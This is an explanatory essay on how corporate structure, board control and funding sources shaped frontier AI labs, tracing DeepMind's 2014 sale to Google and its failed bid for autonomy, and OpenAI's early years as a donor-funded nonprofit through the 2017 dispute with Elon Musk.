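# How ownership, governance and funding shaped the strategies of frontier AI labs

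## Who controls a frontier AI lab, and how to tell whether a decision mattered

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others include Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The labs use similar methods and compete for many of the same researchers, but they differ in who owns them, who can dismiss their leaders and who pays for their computing. A fairly small number of founders, investors and directors made the choices that led to these arrangements, starting with Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014. Those choices may have changed the course of AI, or they may only have determined which company was first to do what others would soon have done. Telling the two apart requires some terms from company law and the history of technology.

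### Why a lab has to choose its funders

Engineers at a lab gather very large amounts of text, images and computer code. They then run a program on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, to adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts the data well. After further training and testing, the lab decides whether to release the model, to whom and in what form: a chat application, paid access for other companies' software, or a file anyone can download. These decisions are its deployment strategy. Its scaling strategy is how much money, data and compute (computing capacity, mostly chips in data centres) it puts into larger models, and how soon.

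A lab has to pay for most of that compute before it knows what the model will earn. Labs spend the money anyway because results have improved fairly regularly as spending has grown, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, called these laws his generation's version of Moore's law in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Moore's law describes the decades-long exponential rise in the density of transistors on a chip.

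Staying at the frontier now takes more money than nearly any donor and most companies can provide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in May 2025 that making the company's services available to everyone required "hundreds of billions of dollars" and might eventually take trillions (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). Altman was arguing for a structure that would help him raise more, so the figure was partly a sales pitch. Still, a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to find funders with money on that scale, who can ask for something in return. Otherwise it must train smaller models and accept a place behind the leaders.

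### The instruments of control

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive decides what the lab trains and releases, within limits the board sets. Board seats therefore matter more than the size of an investment. An investor with a large stake but no seat may learn of a decision only after the board has made it. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive is formally strong but hard to use, because directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company, and a sudden dismissal can scare away staff, customers and future investors.

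Companies can issue classes of shares with different rights, so votes need not be proportional to money invested. A founder who holds 10% of a company's shares, each with ten votes, outvotes the holders of the other 90% if their shares carry one vote each. A class can also carry the right to elect directors but almost no claim on profits. Anthropic issued shares of this kind to a trust, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They advised Anthropic on the design, so their account is more reliable on the trust's terms than on its merits. They report that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The amendment clause in any such arrangement deserves as much attention as the voting rights, because an amendment could weaken or remove those rights.

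A funder with too few votes to control a lab can also gain influence by contract, such as through a licence to the lab's technology, the exclusive right to supply its computing, or a veto over a sale. Contracts can give the lab leverage too. According to Crouse, under the terms in force in September 2025, Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

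Employees have no vote as employees, but they can leave. A few hundred people hold much of a lab's knowledge, and California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that bar workers from joining a competitor. If many of them threaten to leave at once and a rival is ready to hire them, the board has to bargain. But employees who would forfeit stock by leaving have a reason to stay, and those who expect a chance to sell stock soon have a reason to oppose any decision that would lower its price.

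### What directors owe, and who can sue them

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whatever state they operate in, so Delaware law governs their boards. According to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, directors of an ordinary company have traditionally had a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act for somebody else's benefit) to maximise stockholder value. But courts generally let an informed decision stand if the directors had no conflict of interest, even if it lost money, and a board can usually defend caution as good for the business in the long run. A shareholder with a small holding can bring a claim on the company's behalf after meeting certain procedural conditions.

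A charity has no shareholders. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents and may not pay out profits to owners. A state attorney general usually enforces these rules, and members of the public mostly have to persuade that official to act. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring plans tried this in 2025. A group of nonprofits under the San Francisco Foundation petitioned California's attorney general, and the consumer group Public Citizen asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit arm, as Crouse reported. This system is weak because enforcement depends on one public office's staff and willingness to pursue a case.

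A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware added the form to its corporation law in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. A lab organized as a PBC can therefore put shareholders' money into safety work without having to show that it will be profitable.

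The same subchapter makes the balancing duty hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so somebody harmed by a PBC's product cannot sue its board for neglecting the public benefit. A board's balancing decision satisfies its duties to stockholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of the outstanding shares or shares worth $2 million.

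At the labs' valuations, the listed-company rule greatly reduces the stake a plaintiff needs. In a private PBC worth $100 billion, a plaintiff needs $2 billion of stock. If the same company lists its shares at the same value, $2 million is enough, or 0.002% of the company. Listing therefore lets thousands of investors sue, though they are all still investors, and most bought shares to make money.

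Disclosure requirements are also weak. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress and its results. It does not have to publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Who elects the directors matters more than the PBC form, which allows a board to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make it do so.

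### Where the money comes from

Each kind of funding brings its own kind of pressure. The terms below are typical, and individual deals depart from them.

| Source | What the funder usually asks | How the pressure arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Fidelity to a stated purpose; sometimes a board seat | The donor stops giving |
| Venture capital | Shares that pay out ahead of ordinary ones in a sale, board seats, vetoes over some decisions | The fund must return cash to its own investors, often within about ten years, so it wants a sale or a listing |
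| A parent's profits | Ownership, and models that serve the parent's products | The parent's managers set next year's budget |
| Cloud companies | Shares or a cut of revenue, the lab's custom for computing, rights to resell its models | The lab cannot easily move its work elsewhere |
| Debt | Interest and repayment on fixed dates, often with chips or buildings as security | Lenders can seize the security after a missed payment |
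| Public shares | Votes, audited accounts, regular disclosure | Shareholders sell, sue or vote against directors |

A cloud company can be both an investor in a lab and its supplier, and some of the money it invests comes back as payment for computing. Labs also sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity for years ahead. The lab often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Such a contract works much like a loan, with payments due on fixed dates. The lab needs revenue by those dates, which gives it a reason to release products sooner.

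### Contingent and convergent outcomes

Showing that a funder had leverage is fairly easy, but showing that the leverage changed anything requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one decision had gone differently. An outcome is contingent if a different decision, or a different person making it, would have led to another result or to the same result much later. It is convergent if competition, cheaper chips or shared knowledge would have led to much the same result anyway. Whether an outcome counts as convergent depends a lot on how specifically it is described. It was more likely that some company would sell a capable chatbot in the 2020s than that one particular company would do so in one particular month.

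The first evidence for convergence comes from science. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) pointed to thousands of cases in which scientists made similar discoveries independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 in 1922. Merton wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the problem. In 1961 he had made a stronger claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have happened once. This claim is hard to refute, since its defender can always reply that a second discoverer was on the way and gave up on hearing the news. Merton still saw a role for individuals. He complained of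 a "false disjunction" between theories of genius and theories of social determination, in a line quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) tested Merton's idea on large-scale citation data. It identified papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work as a reference, and treated each group as a pool of multiple discoveries. Breakthroughs did tend to come in multiples, but the multiples were not statistically independent. Ten teams that read the same papers and watch each other's results therefore don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

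Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, told 80,000 Hours that competition can drive convergence. In his account, people are free to ignore a new technology until some group adopts it and gains an economic or military advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group. His main example is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms and kept the outside world at a distance for roughly two centuries. Their choice was real, but they could keep to it only while stronger countries left Japan alone. After American steamships arrived in 1853, Japan remade itself as an industrial power within a few decades.

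Dafoe also thinks historians disagree so much on this point because they work at different scales. Those who study individual decisions through letters and interviews tend to conclude that people and ideas made the difference, while those who study centuries of data tend to find that structure did. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. On AI, he leans towards structure. Some of the basic ideas behind neural networks were not useful until long after they appeared, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough, "any PhD student can experiment", so the price of compute determines when a breakthrough is likely.

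Critics of this view object that talking about AGI as something that is simply coming deprives citizens of a say in what it should be, a complaint Dafoe described fairly. The view is also comfortable for anyone who works at a company racing to build AGI. But Dafoe does not apply it to everything. He told the same interviewer that he joined DeepMind partly because, in pivotal moments, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. Even if the timing of AGI is fixed to within a few years, people can still affect who builds it first and how carefully.

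The best-known argument for contingency comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for left or right. Each side of the road becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. Chance puts one side ahead, perhaps because a dog was in the road on the first morning. The other drivers follow, and after that no driver gains by switching. This is an example of path dependence, in which early events, even trivial ones, can fix a later outcome that costs and preferences alone would not predict.

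His model gives the exact condition. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. To simplify, suppose each buyer values their preferred technology by an amount g more than the other, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds r to its value. A buyer then switches to the other technology if it leads by more than g/r purchases. If g is 2 and r is 0.1, the critical lead is 20. The lead rises and falls at random until it passes that point, after which both kinds of buyer choose the leader and the lead can only grow. If popularity instead makes a technology less attractive, for instance by bidding up the price of its inputs, buyers move back to the less popular one and early luck has no lasting effect.

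If all buyers have the same tastes, the model still ends in lock-in, but anyone could have predicted the winner, so lock-in alone is not evidence of contingency. Arthur also assumed that the technologies are open to everyone and that no owner can price or manipulate them, which poorly describes a lab that keeps its methods secret and has a sales force. The later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. Dafoe thinks that people probably overstate many claims of path dependence, because the path that won was often the more practical one all along.

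### Four tests

These theories can't settle a particular case. Four tests help, but each can mislead. The example used here is an invented lab that accepts a cloud company's investment and a year later trains a model ten times larger than its last.

One test of whether a decision mattered is whether the lab had an alternative. The best evidence is a document from the time, such as a rival offer, a draft budget or the record of a lost vote. If a second investor was ready with similar money and no demand for exclusivity, the lab had a real choice. If every other source of funding had refused, its leaders had little to decide beyond whether to continue. Documents can't show whether the rejected option would have worked, and founders' accounts years later may be influenced by concern for their reputations and sometimes by lawsuits.

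One can also compare rival labs that are governed differently. If a lab under a charity's control, a lab inside a large company and a lab under one founder all scaled up tenfold in the same year, governance probably did not cause the increase. But this comparison has the same problem as Merton's multiples, because labs hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and sometimes share investors. One lab's decision may have led the others to do the same, so their similarity afterwards doesn't show that the decision was unimportant. There are also only a handful of labs to compare, and founders choose a structure that suits what they already plan to do.

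One way to judge whether a lab's decision mattered is to look at how long the next lab took to do the same thing. A gap of three months suggests that the decision changed the date only slightly, and a gap of four years suggests that it changed it much more. But the leader also affected the length of the gap. Its success showed the others that the work was possible, which would have shortened their wait, and it may have taken chips and people they needed, which would have lengthened it. Without the leader, the next lab could therefore have taken more or less time than it did. Where Arthur's conditions hold, even a short lead can also decide who ends up with the market.

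Finally, one can check whether the decision was followed by visible changes in training budgets, release dates, licence terms or departures. If none of these changed, the decision probably mattered less than its publicity suggested. Even if something did change, the decision may not have been the cause. In the invented case, chips may have become cheaper in the same year, or a competitor's product may have caused alarm. The lab's leaders may also have settled on the larger model first and then looked for an investor to pay for it, in which case the plan explains the deal. Decisions to hold something back are even harder to judge this way, because a model that was never trained has no release date to compare.

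## DeepMind inside Google, 2014–2021

DeepMind is the earliest real case for these tests. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in November 2010 to build AGI, and sold it to Google a little over three years later. They then spent years trying to regain some control of it.

### Why the founders sold

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) draws on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, to reconstruct the sale. By his account, DeepMind had raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire who worried that advanced AI would take too long to arrive. Google paid $600 million in January 2014, and the early investors made a 5,000% return.

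Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind. The company had plenty of cash, according to Hodson, and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. That plan looks weak in hindsight. Hassabis had already closed one game studio, Elixir, in 2005 after its most ambitious title drew lukewarm reviews and others flopped. Few game studios could have covered even DeepMind's staff costs, which had reached £398 million a year by 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019).

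Facebook and Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy the company. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, broke the news that Google had beaten Facebook to the deal. According to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis, Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The reviewer found conflicting accounts of which bidder promised more autonomy, and thought Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute.

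DeepMind's methods made compute especially valuable. The company specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a game or simulation, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The program starts with almost no knowledge, so it needs an enormous number of attempts. Hodson wrote that AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, needed the equivalent of thousands of years of human play. A lab with enough computers can run that much play in weeks.

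Because DeepMind had more than one bidder, its founders could ask for conditions on the sale. Regulators imposed none, so any limit on Google's control had to come from the contract. *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, a forum essay that calls for a belated review, argues that American, European and British authorities did not examine the purchase, partly because DeepMind's revenue was too low to trigger the merger rules.

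### The conditions of the sale

That contract was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which both sides signed in the year before the sale. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. The board's membership stayed secret, and DeepMind declined to answer his detailed questions about the agreement.

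As described, the agreement was limited to AGI, which nobody had built, and gave the board no obvious say over products, partnerships and reorganisations in the meantime. It would also have been hard to enforce. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, and British company law lets a sole shareholder replace the directors. DeepMind's accounts for 2020 listed two directors, Ronan Harris and Kenneth Yi, neither of them a founder (DeepMind, 2021). Directors whom a parent company can replace are unlikely to sue it. The founders might have sued in their own names, but only if they had signed the agreement personally.

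Hodson also reported that the deal stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. On 31 October 2019, seven months after his article appeared, DeepMind transferred that property to another company in the group, according to its accounts for the year. This left the London company with less that it could withhold from its parent, though multinationals often make such transfers for tax reasons and the founders may well have agreed to this one.

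The founders reportedly also won a promise that Google would not use their technology for weapons or surveillance. In 2018 Google adopted company-wide principles that ruled out work on weapons, and in 2025 it dropped that pledge. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a former employee describes spending several months asking senior people to keep the lab's commitment against "killer robots", while the Pentagon pressed AI companies for contracts with no such restriction.

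DeepMind's health work was an earlier test of its promises of independence. In February 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health to build Streams, a program that would use hospital records to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Suleyman wrote that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and he appointed an Independent Review Panel of outside experts. By the end of 2017 he had signed agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later it became public that DeepMind Health would move into it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice, according to documents that Hodson cites. DeepMind told him that no contracts had yet moved and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

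One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed; a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought it delivered more radical governance than Bracken had expected, because its members owed no duty of confidentiality. They could criticise the transfer publicly but had no vote on it.

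### What Google's money did to the research

DeepMind's revenue came from other companies in the group. DeepMind (2018) reported £54 million in fees for technical services in 2017, up from £40 million in 2016. These fees were far below its costs. According to Bloomberg, its loss grew from £302 million in 2017 to £470 million in 2018. The 2018 loss was equivalent to $572 million at the time, nearly as much as Google had paid for DeepMind.

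Loans covered much of DeepMind's losses. At the end of 2018 it had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year. In 2019 it lost another £477 million, and a related company, Google Ireland Holdings, waived £1.1 billion of loans and interest. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported that the parent company also agreed to keep funding the lab.

DeepMind made a profit of £44 million in 2020 and £102 million in 2021 without having found a market outside Alphabet, the holding company that Google's founders created in 2015. All of its 2021 revenue, £1,365 million, came from research fees paid by other parts of Alphabet. DeepMind's profit or loss therefore depended largely on the fees the group chose to pay. The figures give a fair idea of how much Alphabet spent on DeepMind, but little idea of what it got back.

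Google formally guaranteed DeepMind's funding for only about a year at a time, although the lab expected to work on AGI for decades. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), the directors relied on Google's written assurance that it would support the company for at least twelve months. Such letters are routine when a subsidiary depends on its parent, so this one was not a sign of trouble.

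Within those limits the researchers had a lot of freedom. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that games had been "the perfect proving ground" for algorithmic ideas. The games research did not need to attract customers, and neither did AlphaFold, which in December 2018 beat its competitors at predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A venture-backed company would have struggled to justify either programme to its investors, at least on this scale.

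DeepMind needed approval inside Alphabet. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, was watching its loss-making units closely, and the company had paused Google Fiber, an internet service that would take decades to pay off. AI researchers wondered in private whether DeepMind would be "Porated". Hodson thought DeepMind used publicity to protect itself, since a famous victory at Go had some value for a parent company with a damaged reputation. The lab also worked on extending the battery life of Android phones and on cooling Google's data centres, though some insiders told Hodson that its claims of energy savings were overblown.

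Hassabis's interest in spectacular contests predated Google's involvement, so Google's approval process probably wasn't what pushed DeepMind towards them. In 1997 he had talked about building a program to beat the best human Go player, and he was proposing to pay for research with games before Google became involved. Google's money seems to have enlarged an agenda he already had. The lab's secrecy may also have been its own choice. Researchers complained that they had to get through layers of internal approval before submitting a paper, and DeepMind said this was because it did not want to frighten the public about AGI.

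DeepMind's freedom from customers had a drawback. Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson they doubted that skill in simulated worlds would lead to AGI, because real problems rarely come with a clear score. DeepMind's program for the video game *Breakout* would have failed if somebody had moved the bat slightly up the screen. Paying customers might have exposed that weakness sooner, but they might also have pushed the lab into work unrelated to AGI.

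### The attempt to win autonomy

During the sale, the founders had made demands about a technology that did not yet exist. Afterwards, they sought a separate legal structure for the company. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report by Parmy Olson, which said that DeepMind's senior managers had negotiated with Google for years. One of the founders' proposals was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they believed no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

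In Britain many nonprofits are companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. If DeepMind had taken that form, Google would have owned no shares and had no automatic right to choose the board. It would have become a funder and customer, with whatever rights it could secure by contract.

Google replied that giving DeepMind more independence made no sense given how much money it had put into the lab, according to The Verge's article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). The objection was reasonable, since Google had bought the company outright, had written off more than a billion pounds of loans and was still paying the bills. Alphabet was also an ordinary Delaware corporation, without the latitude of a public benefit corporation, and its directors would have had to explain to stockholders why giving away a leading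 research lab was good business. They might have answered that a long licence would preserve most of the commercial value, which is roughly the position Microsoft later accepted at OpenAI. But Google would have been giving up control it already had, while Microsoft never owned OpenAI.

The founders had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. Hodson noted that many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. But the founders would give up some of their compensation from the sale if they left before the end of an earn-out period, and a source close to the company suggested that Alphabet had pushed that date back by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. Suleyman moved to a job at Google.

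In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The board was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Google said Suleyman had a seat on it, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*, but he was by then a Google employee. Olson's report did not make clear what had happened to the original Ethics Board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

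### Who had the votes

Alphabet's share structure left the final say with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Class A and Class C shares trade publicly, while insiders hold Class B. In early 2021 there were about 300 million Class A shares and 46 million Class B shares, so Class B carried about 60% of the votes. Page and Brin held roughly 85% of Class B, which gave them just over half of all votes.

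Outside shareholders could not have outvoted Larry Page and Sergey Brin on any decision about DeepMind. This was an advantage for the lab at first. Page, whose father had studied neural networks, was then Alphabet's chief executive and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. He could protect the loss-making lab from impatient investors for as long as he chose. In December 2019 he handed the chief executive job to Sundar Pichai but kept his votes. Google still ended the talks over DeepMind's autonomy sixteen months later.

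### Would an independent DeepMind have acted differently?

The rival bids show that Hassabis had a real choice of owner in 2014, but not that he could have done without one. By 2018 few donors could have afforded DeepMind's wage bill, and its research also needed a great deal of compute. If DeepMind had refused every offer, it would probably have had to shrink its plans or find a rich backer within a few years. OpenAI, which Musk and others founded in 2015 partly in response to Google's lead, began on donations and soon ran into the same difficulty.

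The founders asked for DeepMind to become a nonprofit with Google as its main funder. In the short run, that version of DeepMind might not have behaved very differently, because it would have used the same computers and depended on the same annual budget. Hodson, a critic of the existing arrangement, wrote in 2019 that Google had so far not interfered much. DeepMind also did not become noticeably more commercial right after the talks failed. In July 2021, three months after they ended, it released AlphaFold's code and a free database of predicted protein structures.

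A separate board would have mattered more when Google wanted something that DeepMind's leaders might have refused. It could have rejected the transfer of the health division, upheld the limit on military work, or turned down the April 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. The board might not have refused, however, since Google could have responded by cutting DeepMind's budget.

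By 2022 separation would have been difficult in any case, because other Alphabet companies employed all of DeepMind's staff. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google did not appoint a successor. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) anonymously that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google's spokesperson said the change expanded Hassabis's role and gave him more time for science and long-term strategy.

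## OpenAI as a donor-funded nonprofit, 2015–2018

In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about starting a rival. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong of messages that came out through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI or that OpenAI published in its defence. Each side had reason to release messages that helped its case, but the people writing in 2015 did not know there would be a lawsuit.

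### Why a nonprofit

Altman proposed that a nonprofit own the technology on the world's behalf and that its researchers receive start-up-style pay. In June he suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By November he was planning a Delaware nonprofit with himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever on the board. Staff would need the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. On paper, this power was broader than that of DeepMind's Ethics Board, which covered only AGI.

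Musk doubted the nonprofit structure from the start, replying that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. But he shared Altman's worry about Google. He had tried to buy DeepMind himself, and in February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to a New York Times account that a reader quoted beneath the emails, Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

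Readers of the collection disagreed about how much the quarrel between Musk and Page mattered. One thought a clearer conversation between them might have kept Musk from funding a competitor. Another thought Musk would have found another reason to build AGI himself. Altman made the first approach and had his own reasons, so a rival to DeepMind might well have appeared even if the two had stayed friends. It would probably have had less money and found it harder to hire.

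One of the main attractions of the nonprofit form was that it helped OpenAI hire. OpenAI's opening announcement promised research free from any obligation to make money, which appealed to people who could have earned more elsewhere. OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay. Just before the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. In early 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million.

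OpenAI's early openness was also partly a recruiting tactic, and its leaders already expected to become less open. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to share less as AGI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with hiring. Musk answered "Yup".

### The billion-dollar pledge

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion so that they would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI (2024) later reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, for a total of roughly $135 million, less than a seventh of the pledge.

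OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million, the usual figure in coverage of the trial. This is below the $45 million that OpenAI gives as an upper limit. Earlier reports gave much higher figures, such as the $100 million in Mollman's *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’* (2023).

On these figures, Musk supplied a little over a quarter of the donations. But in November 2017 he complained that he had provided 70% of the cash and that several people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. Both shares can be right if most of the other donations arrived later. OpenAI therefore depended heavily on one donor just as its founders began asking for far larger sums.

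OpenAI also received cheap computing. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition.

### What the founders thought AGI would cost

In the summer of 2017, while OpenAI was training a program to play the video game *Dota 2*, Sutskever sent Musk updates that OpenAI (2024) later published in a second post. He explained that a large computer cluster had previously let a lab run many experiments at once but could not make a single large experiment run quickly, so a university could still compete with Google. New techniques had changed this by spreading one experiment over hundreds of chips, and he thought the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

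Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the cost over the next year at no more than $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he believed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He estimated that Google Brain already had about 100,000 processors.

Donors could have paid for the first of these steps. Brockman wrote in his journal that November that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not yet make it move faster. The founders wanted a new structure because of the money they expected to need later. Their forecasts were uneven. The email with the $10 billion estimate also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But they made their scaling plan before the change of structure, when no investor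 had yet pushed them to scale.

### Musk's terms

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. In August OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at one-on-one *Dota 2*, and Musk told the others it was time for the next step. They discussed a public benefit corporation, which they called a "B-corp", with the nonprofit continuing in some form. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered such a corporation under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

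Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. He also wanted to appoint four directors, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever holding three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, because he expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people. On a 16-person board, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

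However, Musk's proposal also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one. Any two directors could have blocked a newcomer, and Musk would have appointed four, so he would have lost his majority only if his own appointees had allowed it. Musk described the terms as approximate and said he was very tired when he wrote them, so the final documents might have dealt with this.

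Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about the consequences of success. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they doubted he would later give it up. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once a company was close to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, so a threat to resign would lose its force. They also objected to a plan to buy the chip start-up Cerebras through Tesla, Musk's car company, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission.

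The letter also criticized Altman. Its writers asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from challenging Musk's terms sooner.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. According to OpenAI, the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operating costs while Musk withheld funding. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's later appointment as chief executive to this dispute.

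### The alternatives

Over the next six months the founders considered several ways to fund OpenAI. The table draws on the emails and on OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which includes parts of Brockman's journal.

| Option | Money in prospect | What it would have meant | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain a nonprofit | Tens of millions of dollars, in Altman's view; hundreds of millions, in Brockman's and Sutskever's | The board keeps control, and donors set the limit on training budgets | The founders tried it for some months and judged it too small |
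| A public benefit corporation on Musk's terms | An initial raise of $200 million to $1 billion, in a suggestion by Musk's aide | Musk holds most of the shares and controls the first board | Brockman and Sutskever refused |
| A public benefit corporation without Musk in control | No estimate | Investors pay for compute and the founders share control | Brockman expected "a very nasty fight" |
| A merger with Tesla | A budget of $1 billion at once, then rapid growth | A listed car company sets the lab's budget | OpenAI's staff did not want to work there |
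| Selling digital coins | $10 billion | Members of the public help pay through a for-profit subsidiary | Safety staff objected, and Musk withdrew his support |
| Shares with a capped return | Investments from four or five large companies | The nonprofit keeps control and receives profits above the cap | OpenAI adopted a version of it in 2019 |

In November Brockman's first choice was a public benefit corporation with acceptable control, and his second was a well-funded nonprofit. His third was to leave with Sutskever and start something of their own. He preferred the existing nonprofit to Tesla.

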